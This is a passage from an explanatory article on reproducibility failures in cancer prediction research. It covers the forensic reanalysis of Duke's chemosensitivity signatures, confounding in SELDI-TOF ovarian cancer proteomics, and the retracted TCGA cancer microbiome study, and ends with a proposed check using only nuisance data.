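1. Choose the cell lines that are most sensitive and most resistant to the drug. For docetaxel, a common breast cancer drug, they used seven of each.
2. Compare gene activity in the two groups and keep the genes that differ most, 50 in the case of docetaxel.
3. Compress those genes into a few weighted sums, called metagenes, and fit a formula that turns them into a probability of being sensitive.
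4. Apply the formula to samples from patients whose response is already known.

The first three steps use no patient outcomes, so a sound test on patients would be a demanding external validation. It would also be the only evidence that a pattern found in cultured cells also holds in tumours. Coombes, Wang and Baggerly, in *Genomic signatures based on the NCI60 cell lines do not predict patient response*, thought this biologically implausible because the panel is small and mixes many tissues. The case for the predictors therefore depended heavily on the patients' labels.

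### Working backwards from files and figures

According to Baggerly (2026), in *Rigor and Reproducibility*, he and Coombes first sent questions to Duke on 8 November 2006 and first reported errors on 21 November. The published description did not contain enough detail to repeat the analysis, so they used the raw data and the published results to infer what must have been done to get from one to the other. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, call this approach forensic bioinformatics.

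The statisticians' best tool was the software the Duke team had posted online. Given two groups of cell lines, it picks the genes that separate them and draws a heatmap, a grid whose colours show how active each gene is in each line. If the statisticians guessed the right lines, the software would reproduce the published heatmap exactly.

The cisplatin signature in a 2007 paper by Hsu and colleagues is an example. The Duke team had built it from a separate panel of 30 cell lines, and the published heatmap showed nine resistant and six sensitive lines without naming them. Baggerly and Coombes first grouped the 30 lines by the 45 published genes and saw no pattern. When they replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, an error they had already seen the Duke team make, the lines formed two clear groups.

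They then searched by computer, labelling each line sensitive, resistant or unused and scoring each guess by how many of the shifted gene names the software reproduced. The first guess scored 30. The program tried all 60 ways of changing the status of one line, kept the best, and repeated, which raised the score to 36 and then to 41. At 41, the software's heatmap matched the published one exactly.

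An exact match on a grid of that size is very unlikely to be luck. It identifies the two groups of cell lines but can't show which group was supposed to be sensitive. The statisticians had to rely on captions, text and the public drug data to determine that.

### Doxorubicin: 122 samples, 84 of them distinct

Potti and colleagues tested their doxorubicin signature on leukaemia samples from 122 patients, counting 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. They cited two public datasets from a 2004 study of childhood leukaemia by Holleman and colleagues. Those datasets also contain 122 patients, but 94 are sensitive to daunorubicin, a closely related drug, and 28 are resistant.

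Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007) suggested in *Microarrays*, a letter to *Nature Medicine*, that most of the labels were reversed. If so, an apparently accurate signature would select the patients the drug would not help. The counts were also medically odd, since most children with this leukaemia respond to treatment.

Potti and Nevins replied in the same issue that the labels were accurate and posted a data file to support this. Its 22 cell-line columns and 122 test-sample columns had labels but no sample names. Baggerly and Coombes compared every column with every other and marked the pairs with a correlation above 0.9999, since samples from two different patients do not agree that closely across 8,958 genes.

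The 122 columns contained only 84 distinct samples. Of these, 60 appeared once, 14 twice, 6 three times and 4 four times. Some repeated samples had contradictory labels, including one labelled sensitive in one column and resistant in three.

The formula for effective sample size shows how much evidence the duplicates removed:

122² / (60 × 1 + 14 × 4 + 6 × 9 + 4 × 16) = 14,884 / 234 ≈ 64

The 122 columns carried about as much information as 64 different patients would. This figure is approximate because some samples appeared twice with opposite labels, and no predictor can be right on both copies.

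Nevins and Potti later gave the accuracy of this test as 81%. The 95% confidence interval would be 73% to 87% with 122 independent patients and is 70% to 89% with 64, so the duplicates alone did not make the result much less certain. A bigger problem is that 99 of the 122 samples were labelled resistant, so a rule that called every sample resistant would also have scored 81%. The signature's correct answers may have been better balanced between resistant and sensitive samples, but the accuracy on its own was no evidence that it worked.

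In a correction published in August 2008, the Duke team said that 27 samples were repeats, because the same samples had appeared in several series of the public archive, and described the remaining 95 as unique. But 38 of the original 122 columns were surplus copies, so removing 27 could not have eliminated them all. The replacement list had 95 rows but only 80 distinct samples. Fifteen samples appeared twice, and six of those were labelled sensitive in one row and resistant in the other.

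A predictor that depends only on a sample's readings gives both copies in each of these six pairs the same answer, so it must be wrong on one copy in each pair. The highest possible score on the list was therefore 89 out of 95, or 94%.

The new list named its samples, so Baggerly and Coombes could look up how the original study had classified each one:

| Duke's label | Originally sensitive | Originally intermediate | Originally resistant | Total |
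|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Resistant | 29 | 10 | 22 | 61 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 48 | 10 | 22 | 80 |

All 22 resistant samples kept their label, while at least 29 of the 48 sensitive ones became resistant, so this was not the clean swap that the totals of 23 and 99 had suggested. A stricter cut-off does not explain the changes, because the doses that killed "sensitive" and "resistant" samples overlap. The errors also raised the measured accuracy of any predictor that tended to answer "resistant". Always answering "resistant" would have matched Duke's labels for 76% to 84% of the 80 samples, depending on how the six contradictions are counted. It would have matched the original labels for 22 of 70 samples (31%), leaving out the intermediate ones.

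The cell line labels were also reversed in the file posted in 2007. The line NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "Adriamycin resistant" (Adriamycin is a brand name of doxorubicin), was in the sensitive group.

### Docetaxel: 10 wrong labels out of 24

The docetaxel test used 24 breast cancer patients from a 2003 study by Chang and colleagues. Potti and colleagues reported that their signature was right for 22 of them, or 92%.

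Some of the disagreement over these patients came from a legitimate difference in definition. Chang and colleagues counted a patient as sensitive if no more than 25% of the tumour remained after treatment, while the Duke team used 40%, which reclassified two patients. Baggerly and Coombes, in *Chemopredictors Irreproducibility*, allowed for that change and still found 10 of the 24 posted labels wrong. The Duke file also left out one patient and included another twice, once as sensitive and once as resistant.

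If the 22 correct answers were counted against these labels, the earlier formula for wrong labels puts the signature's true accuracy between 50% and 67%, rather than the measured 92%. The signature's predictions differed from only two labels, so they must have matched at least 8 of the 10 wrong ones, and each of those matches was an error. The signature therefore classified 16 samples correctly if it matched exactly 8 wrong labels, and 12 if it matched all 10.

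Baggerly and Coombes presumed, but could not confirm, that the posted data were the data behind the published figure. When they ran the Duke method themselves, computing metagenes from the cell lines and patients together, they got 17 of 24 predictions right.

### What Potti and Nevins answered in 2007

Potti and Nevins rejected the reanalysis on several grounds. They said the critics had not followed their method for choosing cell lines, which used the TGI and LC50 as well as the GI50. They accepted that the published gene lists contained errors, caused partly by a software problem, and corrected them. They argued that these errors did not affect the predictions, because the software builds its model from the cell lines and does not use the lists.

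A misprinted list does not harm a model that does not use it, but it makes the work harder to understand or repeat. It also removes a chance to check whether the model makes biological sense.

The Duke software computed its metagenes from the training cell lines and the test patients together. Coombes and colleagues objected that this let the test data change the model. Potti and Nevins replied that the calculation used no information about patients' responses and was meant only to reduce general differences between cell lines and tumours, much as researchers correct for batch effects. They added, citing unpublished data, that the predictions held up when they computed the metagenes from the cell lines alone.

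Pooling without labels is less dangerous than choosing genes by the patients' outcomes, but it still breaks the rule against using test samples to build a model. When Coombes and colleagues ran the software with metagenes from the cell lines alone, it put all 24 patients into the same class, but with pooled metagenes it separated them into two. Coombes and colleagues explained that the largest differences in the pooled data were between cell lines and tumours, so the calculation produced different metagenes, some of which could capture differences among the patients.

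Potti and Nevins took the second result as a successful reproduction of their work. But a predictor can separate patients into two groups without classifying them correctly, and 17 correct out of 24 is well short of 22. The 95% confidence interval for 17 of 24 runs from 51% to 85%, which barely excludes the 50% expected from guessing.

Coombes and colleagues also ran a control that avoids the dispute over cell lines. They randomly chose seven lines to label sensitive and seven to label resistant, built a signature from them, and tested it on the 24 patients. They repeated this 200 times, and about 74% of the random signatures did better than one built from Duke's chosen lines. In their own analysis, which kept training and test data apart, the model classified 10 of the 11 responders as sensitive, but also 10 of the 13 non-responders.

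This is good evidence that the method failed for docetaxel, but it covers only one drug and 24 patients. Coombes and colleagues said that another method, or a large panel from a single type of cancer, might still succeed.

The reply's last argument was that the signatures had also worked in other patients, including some whose outcomes the Duke team had not known. It cited two 2007 papers, the cisplatin study by Hsu and colleagues and a breast cancer study by Bonnefoi and colleagues, both of which turned out to have serious problems.

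### Genes that did not belong

Each row in the data tables holds one probe set, the group of probes on a chip that measures a particular gene. The first lists of probe sets that Duke published were off by one row. For example, one list named 1881_at where the model had used the next probe set, 1882. A single header row or deleted spreadsheet cell can cause this kind of error, which replaces every name on the list with another that looks equally credible.

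Shifting the gene names back by one row made the published lists match the software's output exactly for only three of the seven drugs (5-fluorouracil, topotecan and etoposide). The other lists contained genes that the software did not select. For docetaxel, the software selected 31 of the 50 published genes. Chang and colleagues had reported that 14 of the other 19 were good at separating responders from non-responders in the same patients who made up the test set.

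Coombes and colleagues suspected that someone had included these 14 genes by mistake. If the genes were also in the model, they would explain some of its success, because pooling the data would give them weight even if they did not separate the cell lines. Potti and Nevins denied that any such genes had entered the model. The heatmaps partly support their denial, since the software reproduced the docetaxel heatmap without the extra genes. The statisticians could not explain why the list and the heatmap differed.

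Baggerly and Coombes matched 41 of the 45 probe sets on the cisplatin list, but the four they did not match were the ones that made the signature persuasive. Hsu and colleagues had drawn attention to ERCC1, ERCC4 and other DNA repair genes. Cisplatin works by damaging DNA, so repair genes are a plausible reason for resistance. Two of the four were not on the chip that had produced the data. The manufacturer sold the probes as a pair of chips, A and B, and the cell-line study had used only A.

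No analysis of those data could have selected the two missing probe sets, so they must have come from somewhere else. ERCC1 or ERCC4 had also appeared as unexplained extras in the lists for docetaxel, paclitaxel and doxorubicin. The DNA repair genes gave readers a biological reason to trust the predictor, but they had no connection to the model that produced its scores.

### One drug's data under another drug's name

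Cyclophosphamide is a prodrug that the body has to convert into its active form, so it has almost no direct effect on cells in a dish. The NCI-60 cell lines all respond to it nearly the same way, which leaves no sensitive and resistant lines to compare. Potti and colleagues nevertheless reported a cyclophosphamide signature that predicted patients' responses with a p-value of 0.003. Baggerly and Coombes found that the cell lines listed for it were a subset of the ones used for a different drug, pemetrexed. The pemetrexed data do separate those lines into sensitive and resistant groups.

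In 2009 Augustine and colleagues published a signature for temozolomide, a melanoma drug. Its heatmap, said to show 15 cell lines from the NCI-60, was identical to the one for cisplatin, which came from the other panel of 30 lines. The accompanying gene list did not fit cisplatin. After the statisticians contacted the journal, it published a correction with a new heatmap of 10 lines and 150 genes instead of 15 lines and 45 genes, so the original gene list did not fit the new heatmap either. According to the new caption, 93 of the genes were more active in the resistant lines, but Baggerly and Coombes counted about 110 by eye.

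They then collected every statement they could find about which cell lines the Duke team had treated as sensitive or resistant, from 12 sources covering 10 drugs. For every drug with more than one source, at least one source reversed the two groups relative to another. Duke was using one of the reversed signatures, for pemetrexed, in a trial.

Swapping the two groups should turn a better-than-chance signature into a worse-than-chance one. Yet the Duke papers reported better-than-chance results for the same drugs with the groups in either order. According to the public drug data, the 2006 paper's heatmaps for paclitaxel, doxorubicin and 5-fluorouracil were reversed. A 2008 paper from the same laboratory had correct heatmaps for paclitaxel and doxorubicin but reversed ones for 5-fluorouracil and cyclophosphamide. All the reported predictions for patients were better than chance, although the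 2006 result for 5-fluorouracil was weak.

This means that readers could not tell from the papers whether a high score was a reason to give a patient the drug or to withhold it. It does not prove that the results were impossible, because a heatmap might have the wrong caption even though the model behind it is right.

### The combination test in breast cancer

The study by Bonnefoi and colleagues looked like the strongest support for the method. It used tumours from a European trial in which patients with breast cancer received either TET (docetaxel and epirubicin) or FEC (fluorouracil, epirubicin and cyclophosphamide). Bonnefoi and colleagues suggested that choosing the treatment by signature could have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%.

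Baggerly and Coombes read the run date and the scanner from each microarray's raw file. The arrays fell into three blocks by run date. Half of the FEC patients were in the first block and half in the second. All the TET patients were in the third, which the laboratory had run on a different scanner from the first two. Treatment and run date were therefore completely confounded, and nobody could tell whether any difference between the TET and FEC samples came from the patients or the equipment.

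This kind of batch effect could distort any comparison between the two treatments, including the projected rise from 44% to 70%. It does not explain the high accuracy within the FEC group, where every patient had the same drugs. The best single signature in that group was for cyclophosphamide, with a reported AUC of 0.943. Using the published genes and the public cell-line data, Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348, which is worse than guessing.

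They described their figure as an approximation because they had to translate the gene list from one type of chip to another. A rough translation could lower the AUC somewhat, but hardly by 0.6. Swapped labels would not explain the gap either, because reversing the predictions of a model with an AUC of 0.348 gives 0.652, still far below 0.943.

The rules for combining several drugs also differed between studies. With P for the predicted probability that a patient is sensitive to a drug, the Duke team had used three:

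- For paclitaxel, fluorouracil, doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide together, in the 2006 paper, they added the four values of P and subtracted their product.
- For TET, they took the larger of the values for epirubicin and docetaxel.
- For FEC, they multiplied the sum of the three values by 5/8 and subtracted 1/4.

If every drug has P = 0.5, these rules give 1.94, 0.50 and 0.69. The first value is too high to be a probability, and if the four drugs acted independently, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94. In practice, all the values from the first rule were above 1, and someone rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. None of the papers explained the rules. Baggerly and Coombes worked them out from spreadsheet formulas and the numbers themselves, and noted that it was unclear which rule the 2007 study had validated.

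Nevins defended the study in 2009 as a blinded validation, meaning the Duke team had not known the patients' outcomes when it made its predictions. According to The Cancer Letter's *New Perspective on Nevins and Potti*, the European co-authors disagreed within days and showed that the dataset they had sent to Duke contained the outcomes.

### Samples chosen because they fitted

In spring 2008 Bradford Perez, a medical student who had spent seven months in Potti's laboratory, wrote a memo explaining why he was leaving. The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research, published it seven years later. *The Med Student's Memo* (Perez, 2015) describes problems with samples that had disappeared from the data files, so an outsider could not have seen these problems in the files.

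One example was a predictor of sensitivity to radiation. The laboratory split 59 cell lines into a sensitive half and a resistant half, then kept only those that fitted the model best in cross-validation, which removed more than half of them. Perez found the same practice in the laboratory's chemotherapy predictors, where it sometimes removed almost half of the samples.

If a team removes every sample the model gets wrong and none that it gets right, the measured accuracy is 100%, whatever the true accuracy. For example, a model that guesses would get about half of 59 lines right, and removing the others would leave about 30 lines, all of them correctly predicted.

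Perez also objected that the laboratory chose genes once, by comparing all the samples, before it began cross-validation. This is a form of data leakage, and he had found that the procedure could reach an accuracy above 90% on random data. He reported that different versions of the laboratory's software gave drastically different results, and that two predictors for the same drug, built for different chips, agreed very poorly.

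In *Nevins and Potti Respond To Perez's Questions and Worries*, Nevins and Potti confirmed that they had sometimes used cross-validation results to select samples, and accepted that this alone could lead to overly optimistic predictions. In their defence, they said they had tried to follow it with a test on independent samples, and that where they had no such samples, the same method had passed independent tests elsewhere.

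This defence is fair in principle, because a biased choice of training samples cannot inflate a score on an independent test set, and a good result there would show that the method worked anyway. But it depends entirely on the test sets, and those for doxorubicin and docetaxel had wrong and contradictory labels. Perez had drawn the same conclusion and recommended that others repeat the validations blindly, with test data obtained directly from the original sources, not through the laboratory.

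Nevins and Potti thanked Perez for spotting the repeated doxorubicin samples, which they said had arisen at St. Jude, the children's hospital that supplied the data. They wrote that removing the repeats lowered the accuracy from 81% to 76%, so the signature was still valid. A five-point drop is consistent with the modest effect that duplicates alone would have. However, the comparison kept the same labels, and at least 29 of the 80 distinct samples in the replacement list that followed were mislabelled.

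### Labelling errors or manipulation

In 2007 Coombes, Wang and Baggerly wrote that they did not believe any of the errors were intentional. Many do look like accidents. Shifted gene names did not improve the scores, and contradictory duplicates lower the highest score a predictor can reach, so someone trying to inflate a result would have no reason to introduce either.

More errors came to light in November 2009, when Duke posted the data for 59 ovarian tumours that it had used to validate the cisplatin signature. Baggerly and Coombes, in *Modifications to "Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines"*, compared the data with the public originals. At least 43 of the 59 samples had the wrong name. In the other 16, the gene labels were so scrambled that Baggerly and Coombes could not identify the tumour. A genuine signature should do badly on data like these, so the reported success was evidence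 against the cisplatin signature.

The retraction notices attribute the failures to the data but do not identify who caused them. Potti, Nevins and their co-authors withdrew the 2006 paper in January 2011, writing that they had been "unable to reproduce certain crucial experiments" (Duke Chronicle, *Withdrawal of 2006 paper marks second retraction*, 2011). The notice named docetaxel and topotecan, according to the Institute of Medicine. Salter, Acharya and colleagues were more specific in *Retraction* (2011), which withdrew a breast cancer paper based on the same approach. They wrote that a re-examination had found mislabelled patient responses in some of the test sets, and that two of the signatures did not predict response when the correct labels were used.

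In March 2011, Nevins went a little further and told an Institute of Medicine committee that there had been "nonrandom data corruption", according to *Duke Scandal Timeline*. The word "nonrandom" is important because random errors are unlikely to explain high accuracy in test after test.

Errors that favour the model are a reason for suspicion, but they can't establish intent. They can be accidental, for example if researchers recheck the data only after a disappointing result.

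The Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, did find intent to improve the results. It reviewed Duke's own investigation and did further analysis. NIH's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) lists three sets of data that it found Potti had altered to make predictors look more accurate:

- In a manuscript about the doxorubicin predictor, he reversed the responder status of 24 of 133 patients.
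- In a file he gave to a colleague in 2008, he switched the recorded outcome for 46 of 89 samples used to validate a predictor of lung cancer recurrence.
- In data sent to the National Cancer Institute in 2010, he changed drug-sensitivity values for the cisplatin predictor.

Reversing 24 of 133 labels can raise measured accuracy by at most 24/133, or 18 percentage points. The full gain occurs only if the predictor was wrong about all 24 patients. A predictor that was right about 80 of the 133 patients (60%) would then score 104 (78%). Reversing 24 labels picked at random would lower the same predictor's score by about four points on average.

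For the 46 of 89 samples, the same arithmetic gives a maximum gain of 52 percentage points. Only a predictor that was wrong on all 46 could gain that much, and it would have been correct on at most 48% of the 89 samples, no better than chance.

The agency also found that nine papers, including the one from 2006, contained false data because Potti had disregarded accepted scientific methods. Duke's investigation led to the retraction of all nine. Potti settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to five years of supervision if he returned to research funded by the US Public Health Service.

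The agency's findings concern Potti alone and do not cover every error the reanalysis uncovered. The 24 reversed doxorubicin labels were in a later manuscript, not in the 122 samples from 2006. For the 2006 paper, the agency named the topotecan and docetaxel predictors. It made no specific finding about how sensitive leukaemia samples came to be labelled resistant in the doxorubicin test, so that question remains open.

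## Laboratory artefacts that matched the diagnosis: ovarian proteomics and the cancer microbiome

A test set with correct labels and no duplicates can still inflate a score if a laboratory handled patients and controls differently. Suppose a technician runs 100 cancer samples on Monday and 100 healthy ones on Tuesday, and the machine reads slightly high on Mondays. If the 200 samples are split at random into training and test halves, the model will learn to classify high readings as cancer and will score close to 100% on the test half. In a clinic that tests people with and without cancer on the same day, it would do no better than chance.

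Both halves contain the same batch effect, so the test cannot expose it. The Duke data had a version of this problem because the two treatment groups in the European breast cancer trial were run on different dates. In *Forensic Bioinformatics*, a talk to an Institute of Medicine committee, Baggerly (2011) called complete confounding a "frequent occurrence".

### A blood test for ovarian cancer

Doctors often find ovarian cancer too late to cure it. In 2002 Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern of proteins in blood serum could reveal the disease even at an early stage. They built a model on samples from 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 healthy women, then tested it on samples from another 50 women with cancer, another 50 healthy women and 16 women with benign disease. The model correctly classified all 50 cancers and 47 of the 50 healthy samples, and it placed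 all 16 benign samples in neither group. No sample was in both the training and test sets, according to the Institute of Medicine.

The team used a form of mass spectrometry called SELDI-TOF. A technician puts serum on a chip whose coating binds certain proteins, then adds a chemical that absorbs laser light. A laser pulse turns the proteins into charged gas, an electric field drives them down a tube, and a detector counts them as they arrive. Arrival time gives each molecule's mass-to-charge ratio. Each sample yielded 15,154 readings, and a search program looked for a small set that separated cancers from controls. The program could select any reading that differed between the groups, whatever the cause, because it did not first identify the peaks that ideally correspond to proteins.

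The team put three datasets online:

- The *Lancet* set holds the 216 original samples.
- The repeat set holds the same 216 samples, run on a different type of chip.
- The robot set holds new samples from 162 women with cancer and 91 without. A robot prepared them for the same type of chip as the repeat set.

In *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) compared the *Lancet* set with the repeat set. In the *Lancet* set, the readings for the 16 benign samples differed sharply from the other 200 and closely resembled those in the repeat set. The laboratory had apparently changed its procedure before finishing the first experiment, although the *Lancet* paper described the samples as intermingled on the same chips. The benign samples did not stand out in the repeat set. The model had therefore probably separated these 16 women because of the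 change in procedure rather than their disease.

Baggerly and colleagues could not check the main result, 97 correct out of 100, because the posted readings had gone through baseline subtraction, which removes background signal and cannot be reversed. The robot set had not gone through this step, and the published pattern did separate its cancers from its controls. But the statisticians could also separate them using the noise regions of the readings, which suggests that the laboratory had processed the two groups differently. Sorace and Zhan had reached a similar result in 2003 with routine statistical methods, according to the Institute of Medicine.

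A single reading from the published pattern correctly classified 238 of the 253 samples in the robot set (94%). It lies towards the low-mass end, which analysts normally ignore because the light-absorbing chemical adds noise there. If the reading reflected cancer, it should also have worked in the repeat set, but there the peak became a valley and the difference between the groups reversed. The mass scales of the two sets also differed by more than 1%, against a stated accuracy of 0.1%, but correcting for this did not help.

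The failure to transfer is weaker evidence than the noise result, because baseline subtraction had altered the repeat set. The noise result does not depend on comparing datasets, but it concerns the robot set, so it is only indirect evidence about the 97 out of 100 reported in *The Lancet*.

Petricoin and his co-author Lance Liotta disputed the criticisms. According to the medical news site MDedge, defenders of the work argued that people can misread data if they reanalyse it without talking to those who produced it. Baggerly recalled in his 2011 talk that *The Lancet* had rejected the statisticians' letter as "too technical for our readership".

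Correlogic, a company that had worked on the original study, was developing a commercial test called OvaCheck. Two large laboratory companies planned to sell it in 2004, and marketing materials appeared at a medical conference before anyone had published a validation study. On 12 July 2004 the FDA told Correlogic in a letter that the test was subject to regulation as a medical device. Correlogic disagreed, but the test never reached the public. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2010, and the competitor that bought it had no plans to sell OvaCheck.

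OvaCheck used a different form of mass spectrometry, and its developer said the dispute would not affect the test. But if samples are handled differently before they reach the machine, a better machine does not solve the problem and may only measure the difference more precisely.

### Naming the cancer from microbial DNA

A similar problem appeared in 2020 in a much larger dataset, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). This US project sequenced thousands of tumours, along with normal tissue and blood from the same patients. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, called reads, and a few of these may come from microbes in the sample. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched the TCGA data for microbial reads and trained models to recognise each type of cancer from them.

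The models distinguished 32 of 33 cancer types from all the others, most with an accuracy of 95% to 100%. They also worked on blood for 20 types, which raised hopes of a simple screening test. The study was central to the founding of the start-up Micronoma, and other papers cited it 610 times before its retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024).

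Some of the microbes were odd. For example, the most important one for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues did not treat this as a fatal flaw, but it led them to look more closely at the data, where they found two faults.

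### Human DNA counted as microbial

The first fault came from the way Poore and colleagues counted microbes:

1. They started with the reads that TCGA had failed to match to the human genome. The human reference genomes of the time were incomplete, so many of these reads were still human. In the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues re-examined, 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample remained on average.
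2. A program called Kraken compared each remaining read with about 60,000 microbial genomes, looking for exact matches of at least 31 DNA letters.
3. Many of those genomes were unfinished drafts. Thousands of drafts in public databases contain stray human DNA that someone has labelled as bacterial.
4. The database did not include the human genome, so Kraken could not recognise a human read as human. If the read matched a stray human sequence in a bacterial draft, Kraken counted it as that bacterium.

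Gihawi and colleagues repeated the count for 156 bladder cancer samples, using a database with finished bacterial genomes and the human genome:

| Average reads per sample | Poore and colleagues | Gihawi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

To confirm the cause, they compared the leftover reads from one bladder tumour with 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts. About 1.4 million read pairs matched, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. Adding the human genome to the database cut the count to 10,792. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) later extended the comparison to 4,550 samples in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* and found that half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high.

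Inflated bacterial counts can help a classifier tell cancers apart only if the inflation differs between cancers. The number of human reads miscounted as bacterial probably varied with how samples and data were handled. For example, TCGA matched its reads to different versions of the human genome at different dates. If it processed some cancers earlier than others, the false bacterial counts could indicate the cancer type.

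### Zeros that identified the cancer

The second fault was in normalisation, a step that adjusts readings to remove batch effects. Poore and colleagues trained their models on the normalised values. Gihawi and colleagues found that the adjustment had turned raw counts of zero into different numbers for different cancers.

The shrimp virus is the clearest example. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. Yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A model using that value as a cut-off could find 90% of these tumours, although none of them contained the virus.

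Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether a model could distinguish cancer types from such values when no microbes had been detected. They selected 16,567 samples and 170 types of microbe for which every raw count was zero, so a model could learn nothing from the raw data. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values, which existed for 66 of the microbes in the version of the data they used, and ran the original team's code on the 12,803 primary tumours in the table. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 94% and the median specificity 90%. For 14 types, the AUC was at least as high as in the original paper.

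This is very strong evidence that the published scores did not require microbes. Gihawi and colleagues said they did not know exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong. In the original team's reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues pointed out that cancer type was never an input to the procedure.

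Both statements could be true. Suppose readings from one sequencing centre run high by a fixed amount. The correction subtracts that amount from all the centre's readings, including the zeros, which then differ from the zeros of other centres. If the centre sequenced most of the samples of one cancer, its altered zeros would identify that cancer. This mechanism is possible but has not been established.

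### The authors' reply and the retraction

Sepich-Poore and colleagues tested for that mechanism by training separate models within each of seven sequencing centres, on raw and on normalised data. The raw and normalised models had equivalent AUCs and relied on similar microbes. Differences between centres cannot explain a score obtained inside one centre, so the raw data must have contained some information about cancer type.

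The test does not show that the information came from microbes. The raw counts still included the human reads, and a single centre may process different cancers in different months or receive them from different hospitals. The test also does not explain the result from the empty table.

As a further control, the team shuffled the labels or the counts, and the models' scores fell sharply. Shuffling shows that a score is not a product of chance or overfitting. But a model that relied entirely on batch effects would also fail on shuffled data, because shuffling breaks the link between diagnosis and sample handling as well as the link between diagnosis and biology.

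On the first fault, the original team estimated that only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human DNA, and attributed the lower counts of Gihawi and colleagues to a newer human genome that did not exist in 2020. The genome's later release is a fair defence of the team's care, but it does not make their counts right. Even 1% amounts to about 600 genomes, and a single contaminated stretch in one genome can match a huge number of reads. Ge and colleagues found a lung sample in which more than 54 million reads matched the genome of a fungus. Of these, 99.99% matched the same 80 letters, which included a piece of synthetic DNA used in sequencing.

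Sepich-Poore and colleagues also repeated the analysis with newer methods and still found signatures specific to cancer types. In one version, restricted to microbes that another laboratory had found in tumours, models distinguished 24 cancers from tumour DNA with a mean balanced accuracy of 77%, and 32 cancers from tumour RNA with 79%. But Ge and colleagues argue that TCGA's method of capturing RNA almost never picks up bacteria, so any bacterial reads in those samples are almost certainly contamination. If they are right, contamination alone was enough for the RNA models to reach 79%.

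*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024. Its editors wrote that expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions were "no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the work, called it warranted but said the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

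More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one, which predicted survival and drug response, after reanalysing their data with an updated method and failing to reproduce their results (*Retraction Note*).

### How much microbial signal is left

Newer work supports a much narrower claim. Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, analysed 16,369 tumour genomes from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project. They first tested their method on simulated human DNA containing no microbes. It removed every human read, whereas filtering with the older human reference genome alone, as earlier studies had done, left 5 million.

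They also mixed human and microbial DNA in the laboratory. Despite sterile handling, skin microbes they had not added appeared in nearly all the mixtures and in control tubes with no added DNA. They used these experiments to set a background level for the real tumours. After they removed likely contaminants, only colorectal, throat and mouth, oesophageal and stomach cancers were consistently above it.

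Their main rule for spotting contaminants was that contaminants appear about equally often in every type of cancer. This rule would miss a contaminant from a laboratory that handled only one cancer, which is the most misleading kind. But missed contaminants would create false signals, and most cancers showed none.

Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, studied 8,908 patients from the same British project and found that only colorectal tumours had microbes distinctive enough to identify the site reliably. Of the tumours their model classified as colorectal, 95% were colorectal, and the pattern held in two independent datasets. Ghaddar, Blaser and De (2025), in *Revisiting the cancer microbiome using PRISM*, found rich microbial communities in digestive tract tumours and relatively few microbes elsewhere, although some pancreatic tumours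 also contained bacteria.

Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the broader claim in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*. They compared the cleaned-up TCGA results of Sepich-Poore and colleagues with those of Ge and colleagues across 24 cancer types. For about 20 of them, a cancer's microbes in one dataset were more similar to the same cancer's microbes in the other dataset than to those of other cancers. Ma and colleagues concluded that the signatures are biological and not artefacts of processing.

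That conclusion goes too far, because the two datasets come largely from the same tumours and sequencing runs, with 1,808 samples in common. Their agreement is good evidence that the signatures do not come from one team's software, but little evidence about whether contamination entered the samples before sequencing, since both datasets would contain it. Both identified human papillomavirus well in head and neck cancers, but neither reliably detected *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancers or hepatitis B virus in liver cancers.

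### Predicting the diagnosis from nuisance data alone

The noise regions in the ovarian data and the table of zeros suggest a check that any team can run before trusting a score. The team trains a model only on nuisance data, meaning information that should have nothing to do with the disease, such as the run date, the site, the machine, or readings known to be empty. It uses the same method and the same split into training and test sets as for the real predictor, and sees whether the model can predict the diagnosis.

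Take an invented study in which a laboratory ran 80 cancers and 80 controls over three days:

| Run day | Cancers | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 |

A model given only the run day can score each patient by the share of cancers on that day. Counting pairs of patients gives this model an AUC of 4,850/6,400, or 0.76. If a blood test from this study has an AUC of 0.78, the run day alone could account for nearly all of it.

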